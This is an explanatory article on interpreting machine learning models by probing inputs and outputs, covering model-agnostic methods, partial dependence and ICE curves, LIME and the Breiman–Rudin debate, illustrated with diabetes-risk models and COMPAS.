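# Interpreting Machine Learning Models by Visualising Their Inputs and Outputs

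## What it means to treat a model as a black box

Black-box inspection means studying a machine learning model only through its inputs and outputs. Someone feeds the model a set of inputs, records the outputs and looks for a pattern, usually with the help of a chart. White-box inspection means studying the model's internals, such as its rules or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. "Black box" here describes the way a model is studied, not necessarily the model itself, so an engineer can test a program as a black box even after writing every line of it. Outsiders who can only send queries to a company's server have to use black-box inspection.

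### A model as a function

This kind of study treats a trained model as a function that takes in the features of a case (measured properties such as a patient's age or blood glucose) and returns an output. If x is the list of feature values for one case, then f(x) is the output, and f is the prediction function. Training determines f by adjusting the model until its outputs fit a collection of past cases with known outcomes.

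Models that score patients for disease risk make a good running example. The American Diabetes Association's *Machine Learning Model Accurately Predicts Long-Term Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes one built from the records of 3,365,464 adults at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California. It estimates each person's risk of type 2 diabetes over one, three and ten years. Its features include age, sex, body mass index (BMI), blood glucose, smoking, family history and medication, according to an interview with the lead researcher, Luis Rodriguez (*ADA26*, 2026). The model combines several statistical models, so a doctor who wanted to know why one patient scored high would have no single formula to read.

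Perer's *Data-Driven Healthcare*, a set of slides from IBM Research, uses a toy diabetes model with five features. Three are sensible: the number of diabetes diagnoses on file, BMI and glucose level. The other two are teeth and eyebrows. For a patient with seven diagnoses, a BMI of 22 and a glucose level of 160, the model outputs a prediction score of 0.95. A higher score means a higher predicted likelihood of diabetes.

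Often somebody needs a yes or no answer, so a classification threshold is used to turn the score into a class. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient with a score of 0.95 counts as sick. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* emphasises that a person chooses the threshold and that it is not learned in training. The Kaiser researchers set their threshold for high risk at 1.2%, far below 50%. At that threshold, the model flagged 74% of the people who went on to develop diabetes and did not flag 82% of those who didn't. A higher threshold would flag fewer healthy people but miss more future patients.

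The threshold also affects what an inspector can see. If the display shows only classes, a fall in the score from 0.95 to 0.55 looks like no change, so most black-box displays plot the score.

### Structure and behaviour

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree for diabetes might first split patients by whether their glucose exceeds 140, then split those above that level by whether their BMI exceeds 30, and so on until each branch ends in a risk score. A drawing of the branches shows the model's structure. A plot of the risk score against glucose shows the model's behaviour, perhaps as a line that stays flat for a while and then climbs. A reader can't tell from this plot whether a tree or a neural network produced the scores.

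A drawing works very well for a small decision tree, because a reader can work out every prediction from it, but it is much less helpful for a larger model. *Dimensions of Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, gives trees as a standard example of a readable model but warns that many features or interactions (where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another) can make even trees hard to interpret. Neural networks become hard to read sooner. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how early tools drew them as graphs of connected nodes, and how clutter became a serious problem as the networks grew more complex.

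In the short workshop paper *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) generalised from cases like these and proposed separating a model's structure, which training builds, from its representation, which people see. A model can be transparent without its representation being interpretable, and the reverse is also possible. A thousand rules form a transparent model but are too many to read, whereas a clear glucose chart can be a good representation of an opaque neural network. The distinction is lost when people call whole families of models interpretable or uninterpretable, as they tend to do.

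If that is right, it weakens a common belief, which Krause and colleagues trace to the statistician Leo Breiman, that an accurate model must be hard to understand. A hospital could deploy whichever model predicts best and study it through its behaviour. They wrote that the conflict between accuracy and ease of understanding may be a false dichotomy, but they admitted that they could not refute it and called their two example systems anecdotal evidence. Their caution seems warranted. The drawing of a small tree is the whole model, whereas the glucose chart summarises only one aspect of a model, and a summary can be easy to read while leaving out whatever matters most. So an opaque model can have a readable representation, but whether that is enough depends on the question being asked.

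The "visual analytics" in their title is the name of a field. *Illuminating the Path*, a 2005 research agenda from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Homeland Security, defined it as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". It focused first on intelligence analysts who had more data than they could read. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) narrowed the definition to combining automated analysis with interactive visualisation. Unlike with a printed chart, the analyst can look at a result, change something and look again, and each round can correct a misleading impression from the one before.

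Perer complains that the usual report on a medical model allows none of this. The report is typically a list of the top features and their weights. A clinician can learn from it that glucose matters a great deal, but not whether the risk rises steadily with glucose or jumps at some level, and can't use it to test a hunch.

### Three ways of watching a model

Krause and colleagues distinguish three ways of observing a model's behaviour, according to what the user varies or displays.

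In the mode called item to outcome, the user supplies a case, such as a photograph or a description of a patient, and reads off the result. An input that the user has chosen or edited for this purpose is called a probe. Suppose the user takes Perer's patient, who scores 0.95, and lowers the BMI from 22 to 20 and the glucose level from 160 to 140. When the user queries the model again, the score drops to 0.45. Because both features changed at once, the drop could come from glucose, from BMI or from the pair together. Finding out takes two more probes, one that changes only the BMI and one that changes only the glucose. An interface for this could show a column of sliders, one per feature, beside a score that changes as the sliders move.

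Single feature to outcome means following one feature across its range. Perer's slides show how to do this with a table of eight patients. He overwrites every patient's BMI with 30, leaves the other values alone and collects eight new predictions:

| Patient | Diabetes diagnoses | BMI (set by hand) | Glucose | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 120 | healthy |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 100 | sick |
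| 3 | 1 | 30 | 140 | sick |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 0 | sick |
| 5 | 87 | 30 | 200 | sick |
| 6 | 1 | 30 | 140 | sick |
| 7 | 7 | 30 | 160 | sick |
| 8 | 0 | 30 | 0 | sick |

The model predicts that seven of the eight patients are sick. The user then repeats this with a BMI of 15, 20, 25 and 35 and plots the number of patients predicted to be sick against BMI. If the user plots the average score instead, the curve shows partial dependence, which is the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every row of a dataset.

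The individual rows show details that are missing from the total, "seven out of eight." Patients 1 and 2 differ only in glucose, yet the model classifies the one with the lower reading as sick. Two patients have a glucose level of zero, which presumably stands for a missing measurement, since nobody could survive it. These oddities don't matter in a teaching example, but both would be worth investigating in a working model.

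Multiple features to outcome is the most ambitious mode, since the display has to relate many features and their values to the outcome together. For the diabetes model, it might group the high-scoring patients and show what each group has in common. One group might have high glucose and a high BMI, and another might be younger people with ordinary glucose and a family history of the disease. A group like the second is plausible, because Rodriguez reports that the Kaiser model identified many high-risk people whom traditional screening might miss, particularly younger adults and people without markedly raised blood sugar. A chart of glucose against risk could not explain those people's scores. Krause and colleagues built Class Signatures, a system that displays such groups for features that are either present or absent.

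Some tools fall between the modes. *PDPilot* shows a page of single-feature charts, each with a histogram of the data values above it. When the user highlights a cluster of cases in one chart, the same cases are highlighted in all the others. It can also sort the charts by importance, which matters because a medical database can hold tens of thousands of features per patient, by Perer's count. VisMaster had already run into this problem with large datasets generally. The standard advice to designers, from 1996, was to show an overview first and let people zoom in, but an overview of a massive dataset may lose the interesting patterns. VisMaster therefore advised having the computer analyse the data first and show what ranks as important. The user then depends on the computer's measure of importance.

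### Where the inputs come from

All of these displays need inputs for the model. Krause and colleagues say these can come from training data, test data, simulated data or a combination of them.

Training data are the cases developers use to fit a model. Test data are cases they hold back to see how it performs on people who were not in the training data. The EU's AI Act now gives this distinction legal force. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. The Act has a separate term, validation data, for cases that help developers tune the training process, but medical researchers often use "validation" for the independent evaluation too.

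Both kinds of recorded data include known outcomes, so a user can check whether the model's predictions were right. If a model does much better on its training data than on new cases, it has probably learned quirks of the patients it trained on. The Kaiser model shows little sign of this. It scored 0.886 in training and 0.883 in validation, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is a perfect separation of future patients from everyone else.

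Simulated data are invented cases. Krause and colleagues describe a "fictional" patient whom the user creates by dragging sliders, and they regard this source of data as the least common but particularly promising. Simulated data let users answer questions that they cannot answer from records. Suppose a doctor asks what score the model would give a patient if her glucose were 140 instead of 160. The records contain her only at 160. They may well contain somebody else at 140, but that person will also differ in age, weight and medication, any of which could account for a difference in score. The doctor can instead create a copy of the patient that differs only in glucose.

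Perer's column of 30s is partly simulated in the same way, with one invented value and four real ones for each patient. In lecture slides on interpretability, Pedro Delicado calls such inputs perturbations of the training or test set.

Simulated cases can show what a model does but not whether it is correct, because no one knows whether a fictional patient would have fallen ill. Users may also set the sliders to describe a person who could not exist, and the model will still return a score. Even when the case is realistic, the score is easy to misread. When lowering BMI and glucose reduces the score from 0.95 to 0.45, the user learns how the model treats those values, but not whether losing weight would protect the actual patient. The model may have picked up a correlation that has no bearing on that medical question.

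### One case or the whole model

A question about a model can be local, about a single prediction ("Why did this patient score 0.95?"), or global, about the model's behaviour over all its cases ("Does risk rise with glucose?"). *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* classifies explanations by this scope and allows for a scope in between, which the LMU slides call regional. A finding that holds only for patients over 60 would be regional.

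The distinction between local and global is separate from the three modes. A single probe is local. A partial dependence curve is global because it averages over all eight patients in the dataset. Varying one feature for one patient, such as moving patient 7's BMI from 15 to 35, gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which is local. An answer at one scope may not hold at the other. Predicted risk can rise with BMI on average while a particular patient's score hardly changes, so a doctor seeing that patient needs to know which kind of curve the chart shows.

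### Why anyone would want to

Krause and colleagues begin by conceding that interpretation is often unnecessary. It takes human effort and people make mistakes at it, so for some tasks it is enough to build a model, test it and use it. Their examples are chess, which is reasonable, and face recognition, which is more doubtful because a false match can harm the person concerned. They then give three reasons for wanting interpretation anyway. *Goals of Interpretability* lists nearly the same ones: to improve a model, to justify it and to discover insights.

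In discovery, analysts use the model to learn about the world. A model that predicts diabetes well has learned regularities from millions of records, and some of these may be new to medicine. Analysts look for them mostly with global displays, and treat any pattern they find as a hypothesis to test by other means.

Accountability matters when a model influences decisions about people. Some clinicians already use diabetes risk scores with their patients. *Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits* (2026) reports on a US health organisation that built a prediction model into its clinical routine and surveyed 2,500 patients with prediabetes. A patient who hears that her risk is high can reasonably ask why, and a curve averaged over thousands of other people does not explain her own score.

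Developers need to find where a model fails and to choose between candidate models. An odd bend in a curve can lead them to a fault in the data that doesn't show up in an overall accuracy figure. Two models may also score equally well on the test data but differ in how their predictions change when a patient's glucose rises from 140 to 160. A developer can check this by giving both models the same patients and comparing the two curves, even if one model is a decision tree and the other a neural network.

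## Why the method does not depend on the kind of model

A developer can put the curves of a decision tree and a neural network on one chart because the program that draws them uses only each model's inputs and outputs, not its branches, rules or weights. When Perer sets the BMI of all eight patients to 30, the program needs just eight predictions from the model.

A black-box display shows a list of pairs, each made up of an input x and the model's output f(x). The program picks the inputs and gets the outputs by calling f. If another model, g, accepts the same rows and returns the same sort of output, the program can call g instead with no change to its code. The new picture differs from the old one only if g(x) differs from f(x) for some input on the list. The partial dependence formula that Krause and colleagues give allows this substitution because it uses nothing from the model except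 its prediction function.

A drawing of a decision tree doesn't work after this swap, because it needs split points and a neural network has none. EasySVM doesn't work either. According to *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022), it helps people tune a support vector machine (a model that classifies cases by placing a boundary between groups) and extract rules from it during training. Researchers call such tools model-specific, and call a method model-agnostic if it works on any model that returns an output for a given input. Applied fields now use this distinction too. For instance, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) uses it to sort methods for explaining a patient's predicted outcome, and lists ICE curves as model-agnostic.

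### What the method still requires

The method works with any type of model, but the inspector must be able to query it, and people often have less query access than the argument assumes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, ask whether an inspector may query the model at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the inspector knows all the features the model uses or only some. They leave both questions aside because the literature had too little on them, but the answers matter a great deal in practice. Someone with only a list of past scores can still plot score against glucose, but cannot set everyone's BMI to 30 and get new scores. If the model also reads a medication column that the inspector doesn't know about, the query may fail, or the software may fill in a default value, and then every result holds only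 for that default.

The user must also be able to edit the inputs. This is easy in a table, where it means changing a single number. In a photograph, changing one pixel is usually uninformative, so the user has to edit a whole region and decide what to put there. Some features, such as BMI and weight, are linked, and editing one without the other forces the model to extrapolate.

People have to understand the features as well. Guidotti and colleagues regard tables as the format that people read most easily, and most algorithms can use tables directly. Images and text are at least as natural for people, but a program has to turn them into vectors, long lists of numbers, before a model can process them. A curve of predicted sentiment against the 212th number in such a list would be correct but useless, because people could not interpret that number.

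Comparing two models requires outputs on comparable scales. If one model returns a probability between 0 and 1 and the other returns points from 0 to 20, the program will draw both curves, but their heights are not comparable. The same problem can arise when both models return scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.012 is high risk by the Kaiser researchers' threshold but far below the 0.5 threshold for Perer's toy model. A developer can instead compare how the models rank the same patients, or check each score against the share of patients with that score who fell ill.

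A method that picks its inputs at random can give different results each time it runs. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists this sampling variability as a drawback of model-agnostic methods. An inspector should therefore repeat a run before trusting a small bump in a curve.

### Inspection as a formal problem

Guidotti and colleagues also give the task a formal definition. They write b for the black box and D for a dataset with known outcomes. The black box inspection problem is to find a function f that takes both and returns a visual representation v of the box's behaviour:

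f(b, D) = v

Here f is the inspection method and b is the model, whereas elsewhere f stands for the model. They give the partial dependence plot as one example of such a method.

The survey compares this problem with others that require more. In the model explanation problem, the method must return a readable model, called a surrogate model, that imitates b on all inputs. In the outcome explanation problem, the surrogate only has to account for a single prediction. Transparent box design uses no black box and trains a readable model directly on D.

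A researcher can measure a surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely its predictions agree with those of the black box. Inspection produces a picture, which makes no predictions and so has no fidelity to measure. This avoids the error of a surrogate that disagrees with the black box, but it also leaves the definition without a standard for a good picture. A chart with a single bar showing the model's average score would satisfy it.

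The definition is also looser than strict black-box inspection, because it gives the method access to the model b, not just b's answers, and does not forbid examining b's internals. The argument for model-agnosticism also requires that the method use b only by sending it queries.

### The case for separating explanation from model

At the workshop where Krause and colleagues presented their paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that developers should keep the explanation separate from the model, because this gives them more freedom to choose models, explanations and representations.

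If the explanation comes from outside the model, the developer can use whatever model the task needs. For example, a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative has to handle a huge vocabulary and combinations such as negation, and Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any short set of rules could do this accurately.

Another reason is the form of the explanation. A readable model usually has one form of explanation, such as a list of rules, and its designer has to fix the level of detail in advance. But users differ widely in how much they can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a report of one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked through 29,050. A separate explanation can be made longer or shorter to suit each reader without changing the model.

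The developer can also choose the terms of the explanation, which helps when the model's inputs are vectors that people can't read. The developer can delete whole words from a sentence, or whole patches from an image, and observe how the model's score changes. The explanation is then in words or patches, even though the model never receives them in that form.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate this with LIME, a method that builds a surrogate for one case at a time. LIME makes altered copies of the case x, queries the model f on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

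L(f, g, Πx) + Ω(g)

L measures how poorly the simple model g approximates the original model f in the neighbourhood of the input x, which Πx defines, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME was used to explain how two models classified the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was a neural network that takes vectors as input. LIME produced the same kind of bar chart for both, showing a weight for each word.

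For the neural network, "not" and "bad" both received positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the network was responding to the two words together. The surrogate can only add up the effects of single words, so it split the combined effect between them. A reader of the chart could easily conclude that "bad" on its own makes the network's prediction more positive.

A hospital that replaces its diabetes model can also keep its charts, so its doctors do not have to learn to read new ones. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A very complex model may be impossible to explain as a whole, and explanations of individual cases can contradict one another because the model uses a feature differently in different cases. Feedback is harder to apply to a black box, because it has no readable rule that a doctor could ask to have corrected. Where law or ethics requires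 an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable.

### How common these designs are

Most published designs are model-agnostic. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Chatzimparmpas (2025) tabulates 542 visualisation techniques and counts 395 (73%) as model-agnostic and 165 (30%) as model-specific. These counts add up to 560, so at least 18 techniques must be in both groups.

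The figures match those in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024), which covers papers collected up to September 2023, so they are older than they look. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, an earlier survey of 200 techniques, applied the label to methods that treat models as black boxes "in most of the cases", so the share of techniques that rely purely on inputs and outputs may be somewhat below 73%.

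Popularity among designers is weak evidence that a design works. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that about 36% of the techniques had never been evaluated with users. The label "model-agnostic" also does not mean that anyone has tried a technique on many kinds of model, since 345 of the 542 papers dealt mainly with neural networks.

### Does accuracy cost interpretability?

Displays that work for any model led Krause and colleagues to suspect that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced a system for explaining single predictions with if-then rules, likewise argues that treating the model as a black box removes the need to give up accuracy for interpretability.

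Breiman (2001) is usually cited for the opposite view, and he did write that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He compared single decision trees with random forests, in which many trees vote on each case. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a dataset for recognising letters, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on a diabetes dataset of 768 patients it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

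Breiman's advice was much closer to that of Krause and colleagues than his reputation suggests. He told statisticians to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and showed how with records of 155 hepatitis patients. A logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of them and a forest 12.3%. To find out which of the 19 features the forest relied on, he shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. Features 12 and 17 stood out, and they were highly correlated. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

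Breiman then shuffled the features for the logistic regression. This needed only test cases and predictions, so the method was model-agnostic, though he did not call it that. Neither feature 12 nor feature 17 ranked in the top three. The rankings for the forest and the logistic regression differed because each described a model, not the disease. Breiman trusted the forest's ranking more because the forest predicted better.

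Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also rejects the supposed conflict, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody needs a black box if a readable model can be just as accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about equally well in data from Broward County, Florida.

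Rudin (2025) offers an explanation in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She starts from Breiman's observation, which he named after the film *Rashomon*, that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He once trained a small neural network 100 times and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Rudin argues that noise in the outcomes enlarges this set of good models, and that a large set is likely to contain a simple one. She limits the claim to noisy problems, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy in this sense, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language.

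Others doubt that readable models are enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems cannot be modelled adequately with them, and cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that even these models need explaining.

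For a problem like diabetes risk, Rudin's position seems stronger. The data are a table of meaningful features, the outcome is noisy, and Breiman's own forest gained barely a percentage point. A developer should at least try a simple model before defending a complex one. The forest's result comes from 768 patients, though, and a complex model might gain more from a dataset of millions. Rudin's advice is also of little use to people who can't choose the model. A patient group examining a company's risk score has to study the score the company uses.

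### Rudin's objection and the reply to it

Rudin's better-known complaint is that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

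Even near-perfect agreement between a surrogate and a model wouldn't show how the model works. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model quite well with a rule based on race. That rule would misdescribe what the model computes.

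Surrogates are exposed to all of this because they imitate another model. A recorded output is the model's own behaviour, so it has no fidelity gap. When Perer's model returns 0.95 for a patient, that is exactly what the model predicts for those inputs. Likewise, "seven of eight are sick" exactly describes the model's eight answers at a BMI of 30.

The summary can mislead someone who reads more into it than that. Suppose one model gives all eight patients a score of 0.5, and another gives four of them 0.1 and the other four 0.9. Both average 0.5, so a plot of the average cannot distinguish the models. A plotted line also covers untested values. If the program queries the model at BMIs of 25 and 30 and joins the points, the height of the line at 27 is a guess. Rudin allows for nearly all of this, noting that many so-called explanations are really useful summary statistics and proposing to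 call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. Her objection therefore applies to black-box displays as accounts of a model's reasoning, but not as records of its behaviour.

COMPAS shows why findings about a model's outputs should be kept separate from claims about how it works. Guidotti and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black people who did not reoffend were classified as high risk twice as often as white people who did not reoffend. This finding is about outputs, so it doesn't depend on how COMPAS works. By Rudin's account, ProPublica also fitted a linear surrogate that used race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She is right that the surrogate's use of race does not show this.

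### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Probes could show better than a surrogate whether the model uses race directly. If race is one of the model's inputs, someone with query access can change a person's recorded race and leave age and criminal history as they are. If the score changes, the model uses race directly. Someone with only a list of past scores cannot run this test and may find that race and criminal history explain the scores about equally well.

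No probe can reveal differences between models that always give the same outputs. Suppose one decision tree checks whether glucose exceeds 140 and then whether BMI exceeds 30, and returns a high score only if both do. A second tree makes the same checks in the reverse order. The trees have different structures but give the same output for every possible patient. A neural network or an enormous lookup table could give those outputs too.

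Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help an inspector distinguish two models that compute the same function. Suppose f(x) = g(x) for every x, and the inspector starts with the same query to both models. The answers are identical. The next query can depend only on the answers so far, so it and its answer will also be the same for both models. However long the inspector continues, the two records match, and any display based on them looks the same. The inspector can therefore learn at most which function a model computes, not how it computes it.

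A patient gets the same score from either tree, so the difference between the trees is irrelevant to judging how the scores affect patients. But it matters to a developer who has to repair a fault, because the fix depends on where in the model the fault lies. Breiman's many good models are easier to tell apart. They have similar error rates but usually disagree about some individuals, and a probe on one of those individuals will show the difference.

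### How much of a model queries can cover

Knowing a function completely would mean knowing its output for every input, which is rarely feasible. A model with 50 yes-or-no features has 2^50 possible inputs, or about 1.1 × 10^15, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 36 years. Medical records typically have many more than 50 features, and features such as glucose have far more than two values.

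Inspectors therefore rely on samples. Suppose a model behaves strangely on 0.1% of inputs, and someone sends it 1,000 random queries. Each query has a 0.999 probability of missing the strange behaviour, so the probability that all of them miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes roughly 3,000 queries. The number of queries needed depends on how common the behaviour is, not on how many features the model has, so sampling remains useful even when there are too many inputs to try them all.

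Random queries can easily miss rare behaviour, however. If the strange output appears only when 20 of the 50 features have particular values, it affects about one random input in a million, and 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time. The frequency also depends on where the inputs come from, since a combination that is very rare among random inputs may be common among real patients, or the reverse.

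Even when a query hits the behaviour, an inspector who looks only at averages may miss it. If one patient in 1,000 gets a score of 0.95 where 0.05 would be right, the average rises by only 0.0009, far too little to see on a chart. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows that a developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads people who rely on such charts.

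Outside knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the inspector knows that each of the 50 features adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the values of the others. Then 51 queries reveal the whole function: one with every feature set to "no", and one more for each feature with only that feature set to "yes". If pairs of features can also interact, 1,276 queries are enough. A few more queries might prove the assumption false, but proving it true by queries alone would require trying every input. To know it is true without doing so, the inspector has to look inside the model or trust someone who has.

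## The mathematics of plotting one feature against the prediction

Someone inspecting a model can find out how its predictions change, on average, as one feature changes, without knowing how the model combines its features. The most popular way to do this is to plot a partial dependence (PD) curve. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the curve alongside a method for building a model out of many small decision trees.

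### Partial dependence

Perer's exercise with BMIs from 15 to 35 produces such a curve if the user plots the average score at each BMI. In general, the program sets the feature to a value v in all n rows, averages the model's outputs for those rows, and repeats this for every value on a grid.

In symbols, let x1 be the feature of interest, and let rᵢ stand for all the other feature values in row i. Then

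PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)]

Computing the curve takes K × n queries for K grid values and n rows. Perer's eight patients and five BMIs require 40 queries. The 3,365,464 adults in the Kaiser records and a grid of 50 values would require about 168 million, so an inspector would normally use a random sample of rows from a dataset of that size.

The average includes everyone in the dataset, whatever their real value of x1. The point at a BMI of 15 therefore combines that BMI with the glucose levels of heavy patients as well as light ones. Most of the method's strengths and weaknesses follow from this choice.

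One strength is that PD recovers a feature's true contribution to f when the model simply adds that contribution to the rest. Suppose f(x1, r) = g(x1) + h(r), where h can be as complicated as you like. Averaging over the rows gives

PD(v) = g(v) + average of h

The second term is the same at every v, so the curve is g shifted up or down by a constant. If instead f(x1, r) = g(x1) × h(r), then PD(v) is g(v) times the average of h, so the curve is g multiplied by a constant. Both results hold however strongly x1 is correlated with the other features.

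However, the constant factor, which is the average of h, may be close to zero if h is positive for some rows and negative for others. The PD curve is then nearly flat, however much x1 affects the prediction.

### One curve for each row

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) proposed drawing the curve for each row before averaging the curves. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for row i is f(v, rᵢ) as v moves along the grid. At each v, the PD curve is the average of the n ICE curves. ICE curves need no extra queries, because the program already computes their values for the PD curve and only has to keep them.

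Suppose a model returns x1 for half of the rows and −x1 for the other half, and x1 has the same distribution in both halves. At v = 2, half of the edited rows give 2 and the other half give −2, so the average is 0. The same cancellation happens at every v, and the PD curve is a flat line at zero. An ICE plot of the same model shows two straight lines, one with a slope of 1 and the other with a slope of −1. Someone who saw only the PD curve would probably conclude that the model ignores x1, when in fact x1 determines every output except for its sign. (This is a multiplicative model in which h is 1 or −1. PD recovers g up to a constant, as promised, but the constant is zero.)

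Goldstein and colleagues produced nearly the same picture with a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which each unit increase in a feature, X2, raised the outcome by 5 if another feature, X3, was at least zero, and lowered it by 5 if X3 was negative. They then trained boosted trees on these cases. The PD curve for X2 was almost flat, but the ICE curves formed a rising group and a falling group.

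The same thing can happen with real data. Goldstein and colleagues examined a random forest that predicts the median home price in Boston census tracts. The PD curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, perhaps with a slight decline, but for some tracts the predicted price rose with age.

Raw ICE curves can be hard to compare because they start at different heights. An expensive tract has a high curve and a cheap one has a low curve, and this gap can hide a difference in slope. Centred ICE curves remove it by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point v*, usually the lowest or highest value in the data:

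centred ICE for row i = f(v, rᵢ) − f(v*, rᵢ)

All the curves then meet at zero and spread out from there, by up to about 14% of the observed range of prices in the Boston data. To find out why, Goldstein and colleagues coloured each curve by whether the tract's homes had more rooms than the median. The predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few. The researchers also plotted each curve's slope. The slopes were close to zero below an age of about 60, and above it some were positive and others negative.

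Centred curves also provide a test for interactions. If the model is g(x1) plus a function h of the other features, centring cancels h(rᵢ) and every row has the same centred curve, g(v) − g(v*). So if the centred curves differ, x1 must interact with another feature. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) use this fact to analyse sampling error in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, although they centre each curve on its own average. A PD curve can't provide this test because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average.

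However, a spread doesn't show that the interaction matters for real cases, because each ICE curve runs across the whole grid, including values that are implausible for its row. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the row's actual value. This helps because the curve is usually more trustworthy near the dot than at the far ends.

### Two features at once

PD extends to a pair of features. The program writes a value v into one column and a value w into another, averages the n outputs, and repeats this for every combination of v and w. The result is a surface, usually drawn as a contour plot or a coloured grid. If the model with two opposite slopes has a feature recording which half each row belongs to, a surface over x1 and that feature shows both slopes. If two features do not interact, all the slices through their surface are parallel.

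A surface takes K² × n queries. With a grid of 50 values per feature and 1,000 rows, that is 2.5 million queries, compared with 50,000 for a single curve. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features, so an inspector usually has to choose which to plot.

Two-feature surfaces can hide interactions among three features, just as curves can hide interactions between two. Suppose f = x1 × x2 × x3, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every PD curve and surface for this model is flat at zero, although flipping the sign of any one feature always flips the sign of the output.

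### When features move together

Averaging over everyone causes a different problem when features are correlated. The program builds many rows that look like nobody in the data, and the model has to extrapolate.

An extreme case makes the arithmetic easy. Let x1 equal x2 in every row, with values spread uniformly from 0 to 2, and let the model be

f = x1 + x2 + 10(x1 − x2)²

For every real row the squared term is zero, so the prediction is just x1 + x2. When both features are 0, 1 or 2, the predictions are 0, 2 and 4. The PD procedure, however, sets x1 to v and leaves x2 alone. In the row where x2 is 2, setting x1 to 0 gives 0 + 2 + 10 × 4 = 42, more than ten times the largest prediction for any real row. Averaging over all values of x2, which have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3, gives

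PD(v) = v + 1 + 10 × [(v − 1)² + 1/3]

This comes to about 14.3 at v = 0, 5.3 at v = 1 and 16.3 at v = 2, so the PD curve is U-shaped even though the real predictions lie on a rising straight line.

The 10 in the formula is arbitrary, and no amount of data of this kind could determine it. Changing it to 0 or −10 would not alter the model's prediction for any real row, or its error rate on any test set drawn from this population. Yet the PD curve would be a straight line for 0 and an upside-down U for −10, because its shape comes entirely from a part of the model that the training data never constrained.

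Flexible models trained on correlated data behave similarly. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) simulated 200 cases lying close to the line x2 = x1, with an outcome of exactly x1 + x2², and fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The PD curve for x1 should have been a straight line, but it was much too high at small values of x1. The averages there included cases with a small x1 and a large x2. The data contained no such cases, and the tree's predictions for them were far too high.

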